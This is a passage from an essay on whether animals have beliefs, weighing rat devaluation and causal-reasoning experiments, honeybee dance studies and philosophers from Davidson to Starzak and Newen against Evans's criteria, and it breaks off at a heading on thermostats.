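Adams found that rats with moderate practice pressed a lever less after the food it delivered was devalued, while rats that had practised for much longer pressed about as much as before. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that many studies have replicated this pattern. An overtrained rat will keep pressing for a pellet that it would refuse to eat. *Investigating habits* traces the idea behind these tests to an older contrast between a response to a stimulus, which involves no representation of a result, and an action chosen for its expected result.

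Dickinson argued that a rat forms a habit when it stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of practice in itself. A rat that is still learning presses quickly at some times and slowly at others, so it experiences this connection. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences it. If he is right, an experimenter should be able to produce habits quickly by using a schedule on which pressing faster earns little extra food.

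If every tenth press earns a pellet on average, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets two pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times gets four. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, pressing 40 times a minute earns hardly more than pressing 20 times. Experimenters have tended to find that devaluation reduces pressing more after training on the first schedule than on the second, as Dickinson's explanation predicts.

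Two rats can therefore press the same lever in the same way while only one of them acts on anything like a belief. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour in ordinary conditions whether a species, or even one rat, acts on beliefs. An overtrained rat may also still have a record of what the lever does, though its failure to respond to devaluation shows that this record isn't controlling its pressing. The same can happen in people. Ben, who set off towards the bridge he had heard was closed, may have believed it was closed but followed his morning routine without using that belief.

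### Whether a sick rat expects to be sick again

Balleine and Dickinson applied the devaluation test to what a rat learns from illness. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarizes the experiments, which compared two explanations of why a rat works less for sugar water that has made it ill. The first is that the sugar water has become a signal that illness is coming, which is close to the belief that Evans denied to the rat. The second, which is close to Garcia's view, is that illness leaves the rat with a hidden association that doesn't change the drink's value to the rat until it tastes the drink again and finds it disgusting.

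Experimenters let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill. Some of the rats could taste the sugar water again before the test and others couldn't. If the rats had learned that sugar water leads to illness, both groups should have pressed less. In several experiments, only the rats that had tasted it again pressed less.

These rats apparently had to taste the drink again before they stopped working for it, whereas a person who believed a drink had made her ill would not. One pairing with illness was enough to have an effect, because the rats that tasted the drink again had also been ill only once. So the experiments support Evans's description of the rat. Its illness produced a state that affected what happened when it met the drink, but not what it did at the lever. The experiments also help explain Adams and Dickinson's result, since rats that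 went through several pairings could taste the pellets again after the first illness.

Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the rewards with illness once. Although the rats did not taste that reward again, they less often performed the action that had earned it.

Balleine and colleagues thought the disagreement might depend on how close an action is to the reward. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the drink. After illness, the rats pushed the panel less even if they had not tasted the drink again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing and pulling were the last actions his rats took before reaching the reward.

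To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, with no panel in the way. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do the reverse. After 15 sessions with water as the reward, the rats had one 30-minute session in which they worked for a 20% sugar solution. Eight were injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight were injected six hours later, which earlier work had shown was too late to put rats off the drink. During the sugar session, both groups performed each action between five and seven times a minute. In a test without reward the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the groups did not differ on the first.

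When the sugar solution later became available again, the rats that had been ill straight after drinking it soon performed both actions less. In a second experiment, every rat received the injection immediately, and half tasted the sugar solution again before the test. Tasting it again made them perform the first action less but had no further effect on the second.

Balleine and colleagues attribute the effect on the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which signs of a reward directly encourage or discourage nearby behaviour. The first action depends on what the rat has found the reward to be worth. If this is correct, Rescorla's result shows that a rat's aversion can affect slightly more than whether it eats the food, but the behaviour still occurs close to the food and keeps the rat away from it. The result doesn't show that his rats expected to be ill.

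These experiments also suggest that one state of an animal can count as a belief while another state of the same animal does not. Once a rat has tasted the sugar water again, it presses the lever less, although drinking has taught it nothing new about levers. It must be using what it already knew about what the lever produces. What it learned from its illness seems to work much more like the disposition Evans described.

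### One lever and more than one need

Experiments that make a reward worthless show only that an animal can stop working for it. The many-projects condition also requires that a state be able to serve a new desire, and changing an animal's needs is one way to test this. Heyes and Dickinson describe experiments from the late 1980s in which Dickinson and Dawson switched rats from hunger to thirst. A sugar solution should be more useful than dry pellets to a thirsty rat, so a rat that knows which action brings the solution should change what it does.

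The rats' behaviour changed when they went from being hungry to being thirsty, but only if they had previously consumed both the sugar solution and the pellets while thirsty. Rats without this experience behaved as though their needs had not changed. An experimenter who tested only these rats might have concluded that they had no belief about what their actions produced.

The experienced rats pass a reasonably strict test. They had learned about the drink by drinking it, which does not alter the cached value of an action. They then applied what they had learned to an action they had practised to meet a different need. The agent with a world model does roughly the same when it becomes thirsty and recalculates, except that a rat must first learn by tasting how much it values each reward in its new condition.

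The rat used the same information to serve two desires. This is modest by Evans's standards, because both lead the rat to seek something to consume. But a person who has only ever used her knowledge of the local shops to buy food or drink still has beliefs about those shops.

Navigation experiments test a different kind of flexibility. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in a tank until it finds a platform hidden just under the surface. Savanah (2015), in *Can Rats Reason?*, describes how normal rats that have learned to reach the platform from one starting point swim directly to it from new ones. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory for places, have trouble finding it. A normal rat's record of the platform's location can therefore produce new routes, depending on where the rat starts. But every route serves the same aim, getting out of the water, so this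 is better evidence for the mediation condition than for the many-projects condition.

### Whether rats combine what they have learned

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues claimed in 2006 that rats can reason about causes, which is more demanding. Dwyer and Burgess (2011) explain the idea with an example in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*. Someone who sees wet windows may infer that it has been raining and that the washing on the line is wet too. But if she knows that a sprinkler has been spraying the windows, she has no reason to infer this.

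In one experiment, rats were trained with a light that came before a sound on some trials and before sugar solution on others, so they could treat the light as a cause of both. Later, some rats heard the sound for no apparent reason, while others produced it themselves by pressing a lever. The rats that produced it poked their noses into the food tray less often. They behaved as if they realized that they had caused the sound, and that it therefore didn't indicate the light or food.

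Some made-up numbers show why this would be sensible. Suppose that the light comes on one time in ten, that the sound always follows it, and that the sound also occurs one time in twenty when there has been no light. The probability that there has been a light, given the sound, is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

If a rat has just pressed a lever that always produces the sound, it would have heard the sound whether or not there was a light. So the probability of a light is still only 0.1, and the rat has much less reason to expect food.

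If rats do this, their response to the sound depends on other information they have, as the mediation condition requires. A simpler explanation is that a rat busy with the lever can't easily put its nose in the food tray. Blaisdell and colleagues ran a control that seemed to rule this out. They gave the rats another sound that had always come together with the sugar solution, and pressing the lever to produce that sound did not reduce visits to the tray. If pressing the lever merely got in the way, it should have reduced visits for both sounds.

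Dwyer and others repeated the procedure in 2009 and also counted lever presses during the sounds. The rats visited the tray less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more. More importantly, the researchers could not reproduce the difference in results between the two sounds, although Blaisdell and other colleagues had reported further evidence for it in 2008. Dwyer and Burgess accept that competition between pressing the lever and visiting the tray doesn't prove that rats can't reason about causes. A person turning on the sprinkler at the front of her house can't be at the back taking in the washing, however well she understands what the sprinkler does. But without the difference between the sounds, the smaller number of visits is weak evidence for reasoning.

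In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) tested 20 female rats in 10 pairs. Each rat experienced 24 pairings of a flashing light with a noise over four days, then 24 pairings of the light with food over the next two days. In a 30-minute test, one rat in each pair set off the noise by touching a lever, and her partner in another chamber heard it at the same moments, whatever she was doing. Earlier studies had added up visits to the tray over ten seconds. Bowers and Timberlake instead checked every tenth of a second, starting just before the noise, whether each rat was touching the lever, had her nose in the tray or was standing on one of two platforms at the back.

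The finer measurements helped because the rival explanations predict different timing. If a rat expects food less after causing the noise herself, her visits to the tray should follow the usual pattern at a lower level. If the lever merely delays her, they should reach the usual level but later. Bowers and Timberlake reproduced the main effect, but found patterns of behaviour that contradicted both explanations. They favour a third, based on the fact that hungry rats handle a small lever much as they handle prey. On this account, the two rats respond differently because the one that has just grabbed the lever is already at a peak of motivation to feed, while her partner may have been doing anything when the noise began.

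Bowers and Timberlake add that the rats' behaviour still agrees with the abstract calculation of probabilities. However, they explain the behaviour by a momentary state of motivation, not by information about what caused the noise. If they are right, the experiment doesn't show that rats combine one belief with another, even though rats act roughly as a good reasoner would.

Another of Blaisdell's findings may be better evidence of combination. Rats learned that a sound came before a light and, separately, that the light came before food. In the first experiments, they did not look for food when they heard the sound alone. In later experiments, with the light bulb removed from the chamber, rats did look for food. Blaisdell's group suggested that a rat that can see the unlit bulb knows the light has not come on, so it has no reason to expect food, but that without the bulb it can't tell whether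 the light has come on.

Fast and Blaisdell followed this up with two lights. Some rats learned that pressing a lever earned a reward when either light was on by itself, but not when both were on. With one light on, these rats pressed less when a cover hid the second bulb than when they could see it was off, as if allowing for the possibility that it was on. Other rats learned the opposite rule, that pressing earned a reward only when both lights were on. In one of two experiments, these rats pressed more when the second bulb was hidden, which also makes sense if they couldn't tell whether it was on.

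Dwyer and Burgess think that an unlit bulb may simply be another thing a rat can see and learn about. During training the rats saw one lit bulb beside one unlit one, and the cover removed half of that pattern. A rat could respond less strongly to an incomplete pattern without any idea that the hidden bulb might be on. The experimenters said they were not attributing awareness of ambiguity to the rats. For further evidence, one could let a rat glimpse the bulb before covering it. A rat that kept track of whether the bulb was lit should then press at different rates depending on what it had seen, even though the patterns in front of it would be identical.

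### Allen and Bekoff's objection

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued in 1995 that experiments like Heyes and Dickinson's cannot settle whether an animal acts on beliefs. They relied on a point that philosophers associate with W. V. Quine. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so a scientist can always keep the hypothesis after a failed prediction by giving up one of those assumptions. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after the pellets it delivers are devalued, one could say that the rat lacks a belief about the lever, or that it still wants the pellets.

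Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never claimed a single experiment could be decisive. They had given the shift from hunger to thirst as an example of how an experimenter might manipulate the wrong thing and so mistakenly conclude that a rat was not acting on beliefs. But they thought researchers were more likely to make the opposite mistake, of seeing beliefs where there are none, because people readily attribute beliefs to anything that behaves sensibly. Even sunflowers turning to the sun could be described that way. They argued that anyone who thinks animals really have beliefs must say what behaviour would count against that view.

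They seem to be right about this. Experimenters can check many of the assumptions that Allen and Bekoff had in mind. For example, to check whether a rat still wants the pellets, they can offer it some and see whether it eats them. Each check relies on further assumptions, as checks in every other science do.

Allen and Bekoff also disagreed with Heyes and Dickinson about experiments that use omission schedules, in which a certain response cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks kept approaching a food bowl although they would have done better not to. Heyes and Dickinson took behaviour like this as evidence that an animal is not acting on a belief about what its response causes. Allen and Bekoff answered that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food.

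Heyes and Dickinson responded with the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. With no food following the signal, the pecking gradually died out. The food then returned, and so did the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely.

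This answers Allen and Bekoff's suggestion well. A pigeon might keep believing that pecking brings food if food sometimes followed pecking. But the pigeon resumed pecking after trials in which it received food without pecking, and these could only have been evidence that pecking was unnecessary. The pecking seems to depend on whether the signal comes before food, not on what pecking causes. That leaves open whether the pigeon believes that the signal means food is coming. Testing this would require looking at behavior other than pecking, such as whether the pigeon gives up another activity to wait by the food tray, and whether it still does so when it isn't hungry.

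Allen and Bekoff also doubted that beliefs affect behaviour only through reasoning about what to do, citing an animal's search image of a predator and a bee's cognitive map. People's beliefs certainly have other effects. A man who believes he is about to be found out may sweat, and sweating is not a means to anything he wants. Heyes and Dickinson allowed that animals' beliefs might have similar effects, but asked how an observer could tell whether a belief or something else had caused the sweating. Evans would have agreed that, in the man's case, one looks at what else he does, such as hiding the evidence or preparing an excuse.

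Behaviour that is useful to an animal need not be based on belief, because natural selection can make an unthinking response look reasonable in the conditions in which it evolved. Heyes and Dickinson therefore wanted to test animals where the usual connections no longer hold, as in the pigeon's case. Allen and Bekoff thought that these methods took too little account of each species' evolution and way of life. Garcia's rats lend this criticism some support, because an experimenter who used only lights and clicks would have badly underestimated their ability to learn about illness. Experimenters can address both concerns by using materials that the species learns about easily and then changing what follows from them.

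### Savanah's assessment of rat reasoning

Savanah reviewed five areas of research, including navigation, causal reasoning and goal-directed behaviour, and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that rats can reason. He deliberately set a high standard, counting behaviour as evidence of reasoning only if no process that works without concepts, such as built-in tendencies or associative learning, could plausibly explain it.

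One of Savanah's examples is an experiment on whether rats can tell how sure they are. Foote and Crystal trained rats to press one lever after a short tone and another after a long one, using eight lengths from 2 to 8 seconds. On some trials a rat could take the test, getting six pellets if it was right and none if it was wrong, or decline it and get three. A rat that wanted as many pellets as possible should take the test only if it was more than 50% sure of the answer. This closely resembles Ramsey's method for measuring degrees of belief. A rat that declines mainly after tones of intermediate length might be responding to its own uncertainty. Savanah replies that it may have learned to decline after those tones as a third response, associated with three pellets, alongside the responses for short and long tones.

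He also objects that the effects in many experiments are too small. If a rat reasoned that pressing a lever would bring a drink that makes it sick, and that it should therefore leave the lever alone, it should stop pressing completely. Rats usually just press less.

Dickinson's explanation of the remaining pressing answers part of this objection. If habit and knowledge of the goal both contribute to pressing, removing the desire should reduce it without stopping it, just as people who have given up sugar sometimes still put it in their tea. The explanation also predicts that more pressing should remain after longer training, and Adams found that it did. Without this further prediction, Savanah's critics could use habit to explain away any disappointing result.

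Savanah's exclusion of associative learning is harder to accept as part of a test for belief. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can play the role that ordinary psychology gives to beliefs and desires. On one kind of theory, thinking of a goal calls to mind the action that has brought it about before. On another, thinking of an action calls to mind its result, and the animal acts if it wants that result. An association of the second kind would let a rat stop pressing a lever as soon as it no longer wanted the pellets. Evans's conditions concern what a state does when desires and other beliefs change, so what a rat knows about a lever could still be a belief even if it is stored as an association.

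## Whether the test asks too much of animals

Evans did not say how many projects a belief must be able to serve. Dickinson and Dawson's rats used what they knew about their actions to satisfy both hunger and thirst, while a person could find dozens of uses for similar information. Philosophers disagree about how much of this versatility belief requires, and some think no animal without language has enough.

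### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asks what the dog believes about the tree, an oak that happens to be the oldest tree in sight. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, so these are different beliefs, but it is hard to see what would make one of them the dog's rather than the other. We could avoid the choice by saying only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it. But the dog must still think of the tree in some way. If it thinks of it as a tree, Davidson argues, it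 must have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. It doesn't need any particular one of these beliefs, but without many of them there is no reason to say that its belief is about a tree. In an earlier essay, "Thought and Talk" (1975), he wrote that a belief about something requires "endless true beliefs" about it.

Evans's mediation condition also requires other beliefs, but far fewer. A man who wants to poison his enemy needs to believe that the enemy will eat the food and that poison kills people, but he doesn't need to know what the poison is made of.

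Davidson admits that the need for a network of beliefs suggests only that there can't be much thought without language. His main argument is that a creature needs the concept of belief to have a belief, and needs language to have that concept.

Davidson supports the first claim with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. He is surprised, and he thinks that being surprised, as opposed to merely startled, involves realizing that what he believed was false. This realization is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that a creature must sometimes be open to surprise of this kind to have the general stock of beliefs that it needs to have any beliefs at all.

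The concept of belief includes the idea that a belief can be wrong, and therefore the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. People who talk to one another have this idea, because they can disagree only if they are thinking about the same thing. Davidson compares them to someone measuring distance. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance. If they could move, they could take a second bearing and work out the distance. He thinks two speakers get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, each from a different position. He admits he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to get it.

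Critics have mostly rejected Davidson's earlier premise, that a believer must have the concept of belief. Malcolm distinguished being aware of something from being aware that one is aware of it, and thought that only the second required language. If the dog gives up on the oak, sniffs around and goes to the maple, it has corrected a mistake, but to do so it needed only a new belief about the cat, not a belief about its old belief. Davidson agrees that a person could stop believing that there was a coin in his pocket without noticing the contrast between his old belief and his new one. He therefore needs the further claim that a creature that never noticed such contrasts could have no beliefs, which his critics dispute.

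Young children also make the premise hard to accept. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen imagine a three-year-old who learns that Uncle Bob will visit tomorrow. She starts to paint him a picture, whereas before his last visit she made him a special drink, so her belief that he is coming can lead to different actions. But children her age generally fail tests of whether they understand that a belief can be false, while five-year-olds pass them. If three-year-olds fail because they lack the concept of belief, Davidson must say that the girl doesn't really believe her uncle is coming.

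Davidson accepts that people explain and predict what animals do by attributing beliefs to them, and that there is no practical alternative. But he points out that an ignorant observer might explain a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. The observer would be crediting the missile with a potential for rich and varied behaviour that it doesn't have. This is a good objection in the missile's case, and resembles Evans's objection to crediting the rat with a belief. But it concerns the range of behaviour, not the ability to speak, so it wouldn't apply to a speechless animal whose behaviour was varied enough.

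Starzak and Newen also reject the demand for an endless network of beliefs. If the content of a belief depended on all of a person's other beliefs, no two people could believe the same thing, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. In practice, people manage with approximate descriptions of what others believe. When Davy comes home from school crying, his mother explains that he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Her explanation is good even if Davy doesn't know his teacher's name.

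They reply in a similar way to Stich, who argued in 1979 that animals may have beliefs but that we can't say what they believe, because we share too little of their background. An approximate description of an animal's belief can still help to explain what it does. Starzak and Newen add that we can test whether an animal has beliefs, by seeing whether it uses information flexibly, before we work out what those beliefs are. It may never be clear whether Malcolm's dog thinks of the oak as a tree or just as something that cats climb, but that is a question about the content of the dog's state, not about whether the state is a belief.

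### What the Generality Constraint adds

Evans proposed the Generality Constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It requires that someone who can think that John is bald and that Harry is happy also be able to think that John is happy and that Harry is bald. Likewise, an animal that can represent worms as under a stone and peanuts as by a fence would have to be able to represent the peanuts as under the stone and the worms as by the fence.

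The Generality Constraint goes beyond the many-projects condition, which concerns what a creature can do with one belief rather than what else it can think. Suppose a deer has an inner state that only a nearby wolf causes. Depending on what the deer needs, the state leads it to flee, hide its fawn or stay close to the herd, so the state serves several projects. But if the state has no separate parts for the wolf and for its nearness, the deer might be unable to represent a distant wolf or a nearby bear, and would then fail the Generality Constraint.

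A state can also meet the Generality Constraint but not the many-projects condition. The states for words in Evans's toy language combine in every possible way, yet speakers use them only to understand sentences. Evans needed both requirements to distinguish beliefs from tacit knowledge.

Evans may not have intended the Generality Constraint as a test for animals. *Varieties of the generality constraint* points out that he used it to limit what a theory of human thought could say, and that Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp later turned it into a criterion for which creatures have concepts. Tyler Burge has objected that another part of Evans's book makes belief too intellectual. Grush (2018) replies in *Understanding Evans* that Burge mistook what Evans required of a theorist for what he required of the believer.

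### Carruthers and Camp on the thoughts of bees

Taken literally, the Generality Constraint requires a creature to be able to combine each of its concepts with every other concept of a suitable kind. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions and argues that those with a good rationale support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. A weak version requires only that a creature be able to combine each concept with some of its others.

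Carruthers's best-known example is the honeybee. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive, and other bees follow it. The angle of the dance corresponds to the angle between the food and the sun, and its length to the distance. If a bee can represent nectar as being 200 metres to the north and water as being 300 metres to the east, it can presumably also represent water to the north and nectar to the east. This is enough for the weak version, even if bees can think little else about nectar. Another of his papers, *Invertebrate Minds*, concludes that navigating insects and spiders have beliefs, desires and plans that are in basic respects like ours.

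Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replies to Carruthers that bees do not satisfy the Generality Constraint and that he has not given convincing reasons to credit them with concepts. Their disagreement is partly about which version of the constraint matters.

Another objection, from Camp, is that full conceptual thought requires a creature to be able to use its thoughts independently of what is currently stimulating it. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, explains that Camp distinguishes two ways of recombining concepts. In the weaker, causal-counterfactual way, a creature would form a new combination if something in its surroundings caused it to. For example, a bee that follows a dance about water to the north might represent water there for the first time. In the full-blown way, a creature can form the combination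 without such prompting, as a person can when she wonders whether there is water to the north. Camp suggests that humans recombine concepts in the full-blown way, while many other animals can do so only in the weaker way.

Danón argues that further distinctions can be drawn between Camp's two kinds. Quilty-Dunn rejects Camp's requirement because he thinks that a concept is a certain sort of representation and that having one doesn't require any particular mental ability. He argues that the states by which people and animals perceive objects have the structure of propositions before the creature can use them in inference. If he is right, experiments on what an animal can do with its information may miss some of its concepts.

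Evans's conditions require a belief to be somewhat independent of the present stimulus. A man who plans at home to feed his enemy the food in the shed is using his belief about the food while it is out of sight. But they don't require idle speculation. Even if the man thought about the food only when he saw it, his belief could still lead him to eat it, hide it or serve it, depending on what he wanted.

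### What bees do with information about places

Carruthers and Camp both discuss an experiment in which James Gould put a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake. Foragers that had visited it danced in the hive, but few other bees came. The other bees seemed to have compared the dance with what they knew of the area and rejected it, since a lake is an unlikely place for flowers. If so, a bee's response to a dance depends on its other information, as the mediation condition requires.

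The evidence for this now looks weak. Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Honeybees do not reject dances for ‘implausible’ locations*. Bees might also follow a dance about a feeder on a lake, set out and fail to find it. Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004) suggest one reason in *Honeybee Odometry*. Bees estimate how far they have flown partly from how quickly the scenery seems to move past them, so after flying through a short, narrow tunnel with patterned walls, they dance as if they had flown much further. Tautz and colleagues found that the distance bees signal grows more slowly when they fly over water, which has less visible contrast than land. A dance about food on a lake may therefore send other bees short of the feeder.

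Later experiments give better evidence that bees combine information. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, asked whether bees that follow a dance get only a flying instruction or also learn where the food is. They caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance, released them elsewhere and tracked them by radar. For example, if the dance indicated food 400 metres east of the hive and the researchers released a bee 300 metres north of the hive, a bee that only followed the instruction would end up 300 metres north of the food.

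The bees first flew in roughly the direction the dance had indicated. Then, as they searched, they tended towards the real location of the food and away from where the dance alone would have led them. They seem to have combined the dance with what they already knew about the landscape.

Freie Universität Berlin's *Study with new findings on the waggle dance of honeybees* (2023) makes the slightly stronger claim that bees can fly from their starting point to any destination that a dance encodes. The bees first flew the wrong way, and their searches showed only a tendency in the right direction. Still, a bee that had received only a flying instruction would have no reason to search nearer the food.

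Knowledge of the landscape also affects the dancer. In *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, Menzel and Galizia (2024) conclude that the distance a dance indicates depends on a memory of the landscape that bees build up while exploring and foraging. Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) tested whether bees that follow a dance are also guided by landscape features that mattered to the dancer. They released bees either over even grassland or near a gravel road like the one the dancer had encountered. Their control data ruled out the simpler possibility that bees just like to fly along roads.

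This research supports the mediation condition better than the many-projects condition. A forager uses its memory of a food source to return there and to dance, but both activities serve to bring food to the hive. A stronger test would be whether a bee that had been attacked at a patch of flowers could use its memory of the patch's location to plan a route around it.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

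Ruth Millikan and Kim Sterelny have both described how an animal could have information about the world without having a belief like a person's. Starzak and Newen use these ideas to explain what makes behaviour flexible.

Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu representations", named after a two-headed animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* stories, both describe the world and direct behaviour. Some ants carry dead ants out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. The state the smell produces works both as a report that something needs removing and as an instruction to remove it. Anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell can roughly predict its next action without considering what else it knows or wants.

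Such states can be somewhat flexible. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then takes off. Plovers can learn that certain people who come near the nest are harmless. But once a plover identifies something as a predator in these circumstances, it always puts on the same display. Learning changes what sets off the display but doesn't give the bird other ways to use the information, so Starzak and Newen also describe the plover's state as a pushmi-pullyu representation.

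On Millikan's account, Evans's rat fits this description well. Its illness adds a flavour to those it rejects, much as experience changes which people a plover treats as dangerous. The resulting state combines something like "this food is bad" with something like "don't eat it", and the rat can't use the first part without the second.

Sterelny starts instead with states that are not tied to any one response. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he calls them decoupled representations and says that beliefs "are relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none". An animal with such states needs separate preferences to decide what to do with its information. Sterelny thinks decoupling is a matter of degree, so on his account the rat's aversion is only slightly decoupled, while its knowledge about a lever is much more decoupled.

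Starzak and Newen suggest that a memory is decoupled if an animal stores it for later instead of acting on it at once. They admit that the animal might still be able to use the memory for only one kind of behaviour. Garcia's rats kept their aversion for a month and still used it in only one way, so storing a memory is not enough for the kind of decoupling that Evans's test requires.

One species can have both kinds of state. Starzak and Newen report that vervet monkeys have different escape responses to eagles, snakes and leopards, each closely tied to one kind of predator, but use what they know about social relationships for many different actions.

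### Starzak and Newen's criteria

Starzak and Newen propose that an animal has a belief if it is in an informational state that is sufficiently independent of its desires and can combine with different desires and other information. The state must also have some structure, usually with parts that stand for things such as objects, properties or places. Finally, the animal must be sensitive to new information, group information about the same object or kind of situation, and adjust its state when the evidence changes.

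The requirement of structure is a modest version of the Generality Constraint. Starzak and Newen do not require an animal to combine everything it can represent, and they leave open whether its simplest beliefs involve concepts. The grey parrot Alex, whom Irene Pepperberg studied, could classify objects by five colours, four shapes and three materials, which makes 60 possible combinations.

Starzak and Newen also describe rats in a maze with eight arms. A rat can learn that if it finds ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. They argue that this is a belief rather than a skill because the rat's state has separate parts for the type of food, the place and the time, and because rats can quickly learn new combinations. This is a reasonable argument about structure, but it doesn't show that the state serves more than one desire, since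 the rat might be able to use it only to get chocolate.

Food-storing birds come closer to meeting the many-projects condition. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), which presents Starzak and Newen's work, describes birds that hide both worms and peanuts. If they get hungry within a few hours, they look first for the worms, which they prefer. Once the worms have had time to go bad, they go to the peanuts instead. If rivals watched them hiding food, they hide it again later. The birds use their memory of where the food is both to eat it and to keep it from being stolen, and how they use that memory depends on what they know about worms, time and rivals.

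A sceptic could still attribute these behaviours to separate built-in routines, one for finding food and one for moving food that others have seen. An experimenter could test this by giving the birds a new reason to use the same memory, such as letting them learn that carrying an old peanut to a certain box opens a door to their mate. If a bird then went straight to its peanuts when it wanted company, no food-storing routine would explain this use of its memory.

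### Whether a graded condition keeps the distinction

Starzak and Newen think there is no sharp line between beliefs and other states. On their view, a state is more belief-like the less it depends on particular desires and the more freely it combines with other information. They regard complete independence from behaviour as a misleading ideal, because even people's beliefs come with typical tendencies to act. They think one can describe a bee's knowledge of a food source as a belief, although bees use information less flexibly than rats or scrub jays do.

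Carruthers disagrees. He thinks beliefs must be fully separate from desires. In his view, some species are more flexible than others partly because they can hold more information in mind at once. Starzak and Newen find it more plausible that information and desire became separate gradually as animals evolved.

If belief is a matter of degree, the objection that Evans's test is too strict is much weaker, because an animal can have beliefs to some degree without using its information in as many ways as a person does. But the rat's aversion may then be slightly belief-like too, and Evans thought it differed from a belief in kind.

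Starzak and Newen make this problem worse by saying that we should understand a belief attribution relative to the abilities of the relevant group or species. This works for a three-year-old who believes that her uncle is coming but has no clear idea of what an uncle is. But someone could also use it to argue that Evans's rat believes its food is poisonous in the way that rats believe things. To prevent this, one has to let the content of beliefs vary between species but require the same independence from desire in every species.

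How versatile the rat's aversion is also depends on what the scale counts. The aversion would get some credit if the scale counted responses, since in Rescorla's experiment it affected more than eating. It would score only one if the scale counted the different desires a state can serve.

The step from one desire to two is then more than a small difference in degree. Suppose an animal knows ten places where it can find things and has three needs. If each combination of place and need has its own fixed response, the animal requires 30 responses, and a fourth need adds ten more. If it stores places and needs separately, it requires 13 states plus a way to combine them, and a fourth need adds one. The two speakers of Evans's toy language differed in the same way.

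A score of two doesn't prove that an animal stores its information separately, since two fixed responses would also earn it. The experimenter has to test the animal with a new desire, as with the agent that had a table of cached values. If the animal can use what it already knows to satisfy that desire, further desires make its state more useful but don't change how the state works.

A graded condition can therefore preserve Evans's distinction, but only if it requires that a state be able to serve more than one desire. This standard is lower than Evans's word "many" suggests, and it would probably allow a rat to have beliefs about levers. A defender of Evans might want a higher standard, but the poisoned rat example doesn't support one, because the rat's aversion serves only one desire.

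## Whether the test admits too much: thermostats and lookup tables

If a test for belief is lenient enough that a rat passes because of what it knows about a lever, some very simple machines may pass too. John McCarthy thought that even thermostats have beliefs. The thermostat in his example turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) credited it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and with the goal that the room should be all right. He didn't credit it with any other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

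Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle names his favourite exaggerated claim about computers, McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy admitted that he was partly being provocative, but he also had a practical reason. When his house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, because the problem was a stuck valve, but asking the question helped him work out where to look.

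Usefulness for prediction is a weak standard for belief. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that one could credit the lectern in his lecture room with believing that it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excluded the lectern because everyone already knew that it would not move, so the belief and desire predicted nothing new. Wright objected to crediting the rat with a belief for the same reason. A thermostat, however, switches the heating on and off, and someone who knows nothing about its mechanism can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees.

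### Applying Evans's conditions to a thermostat

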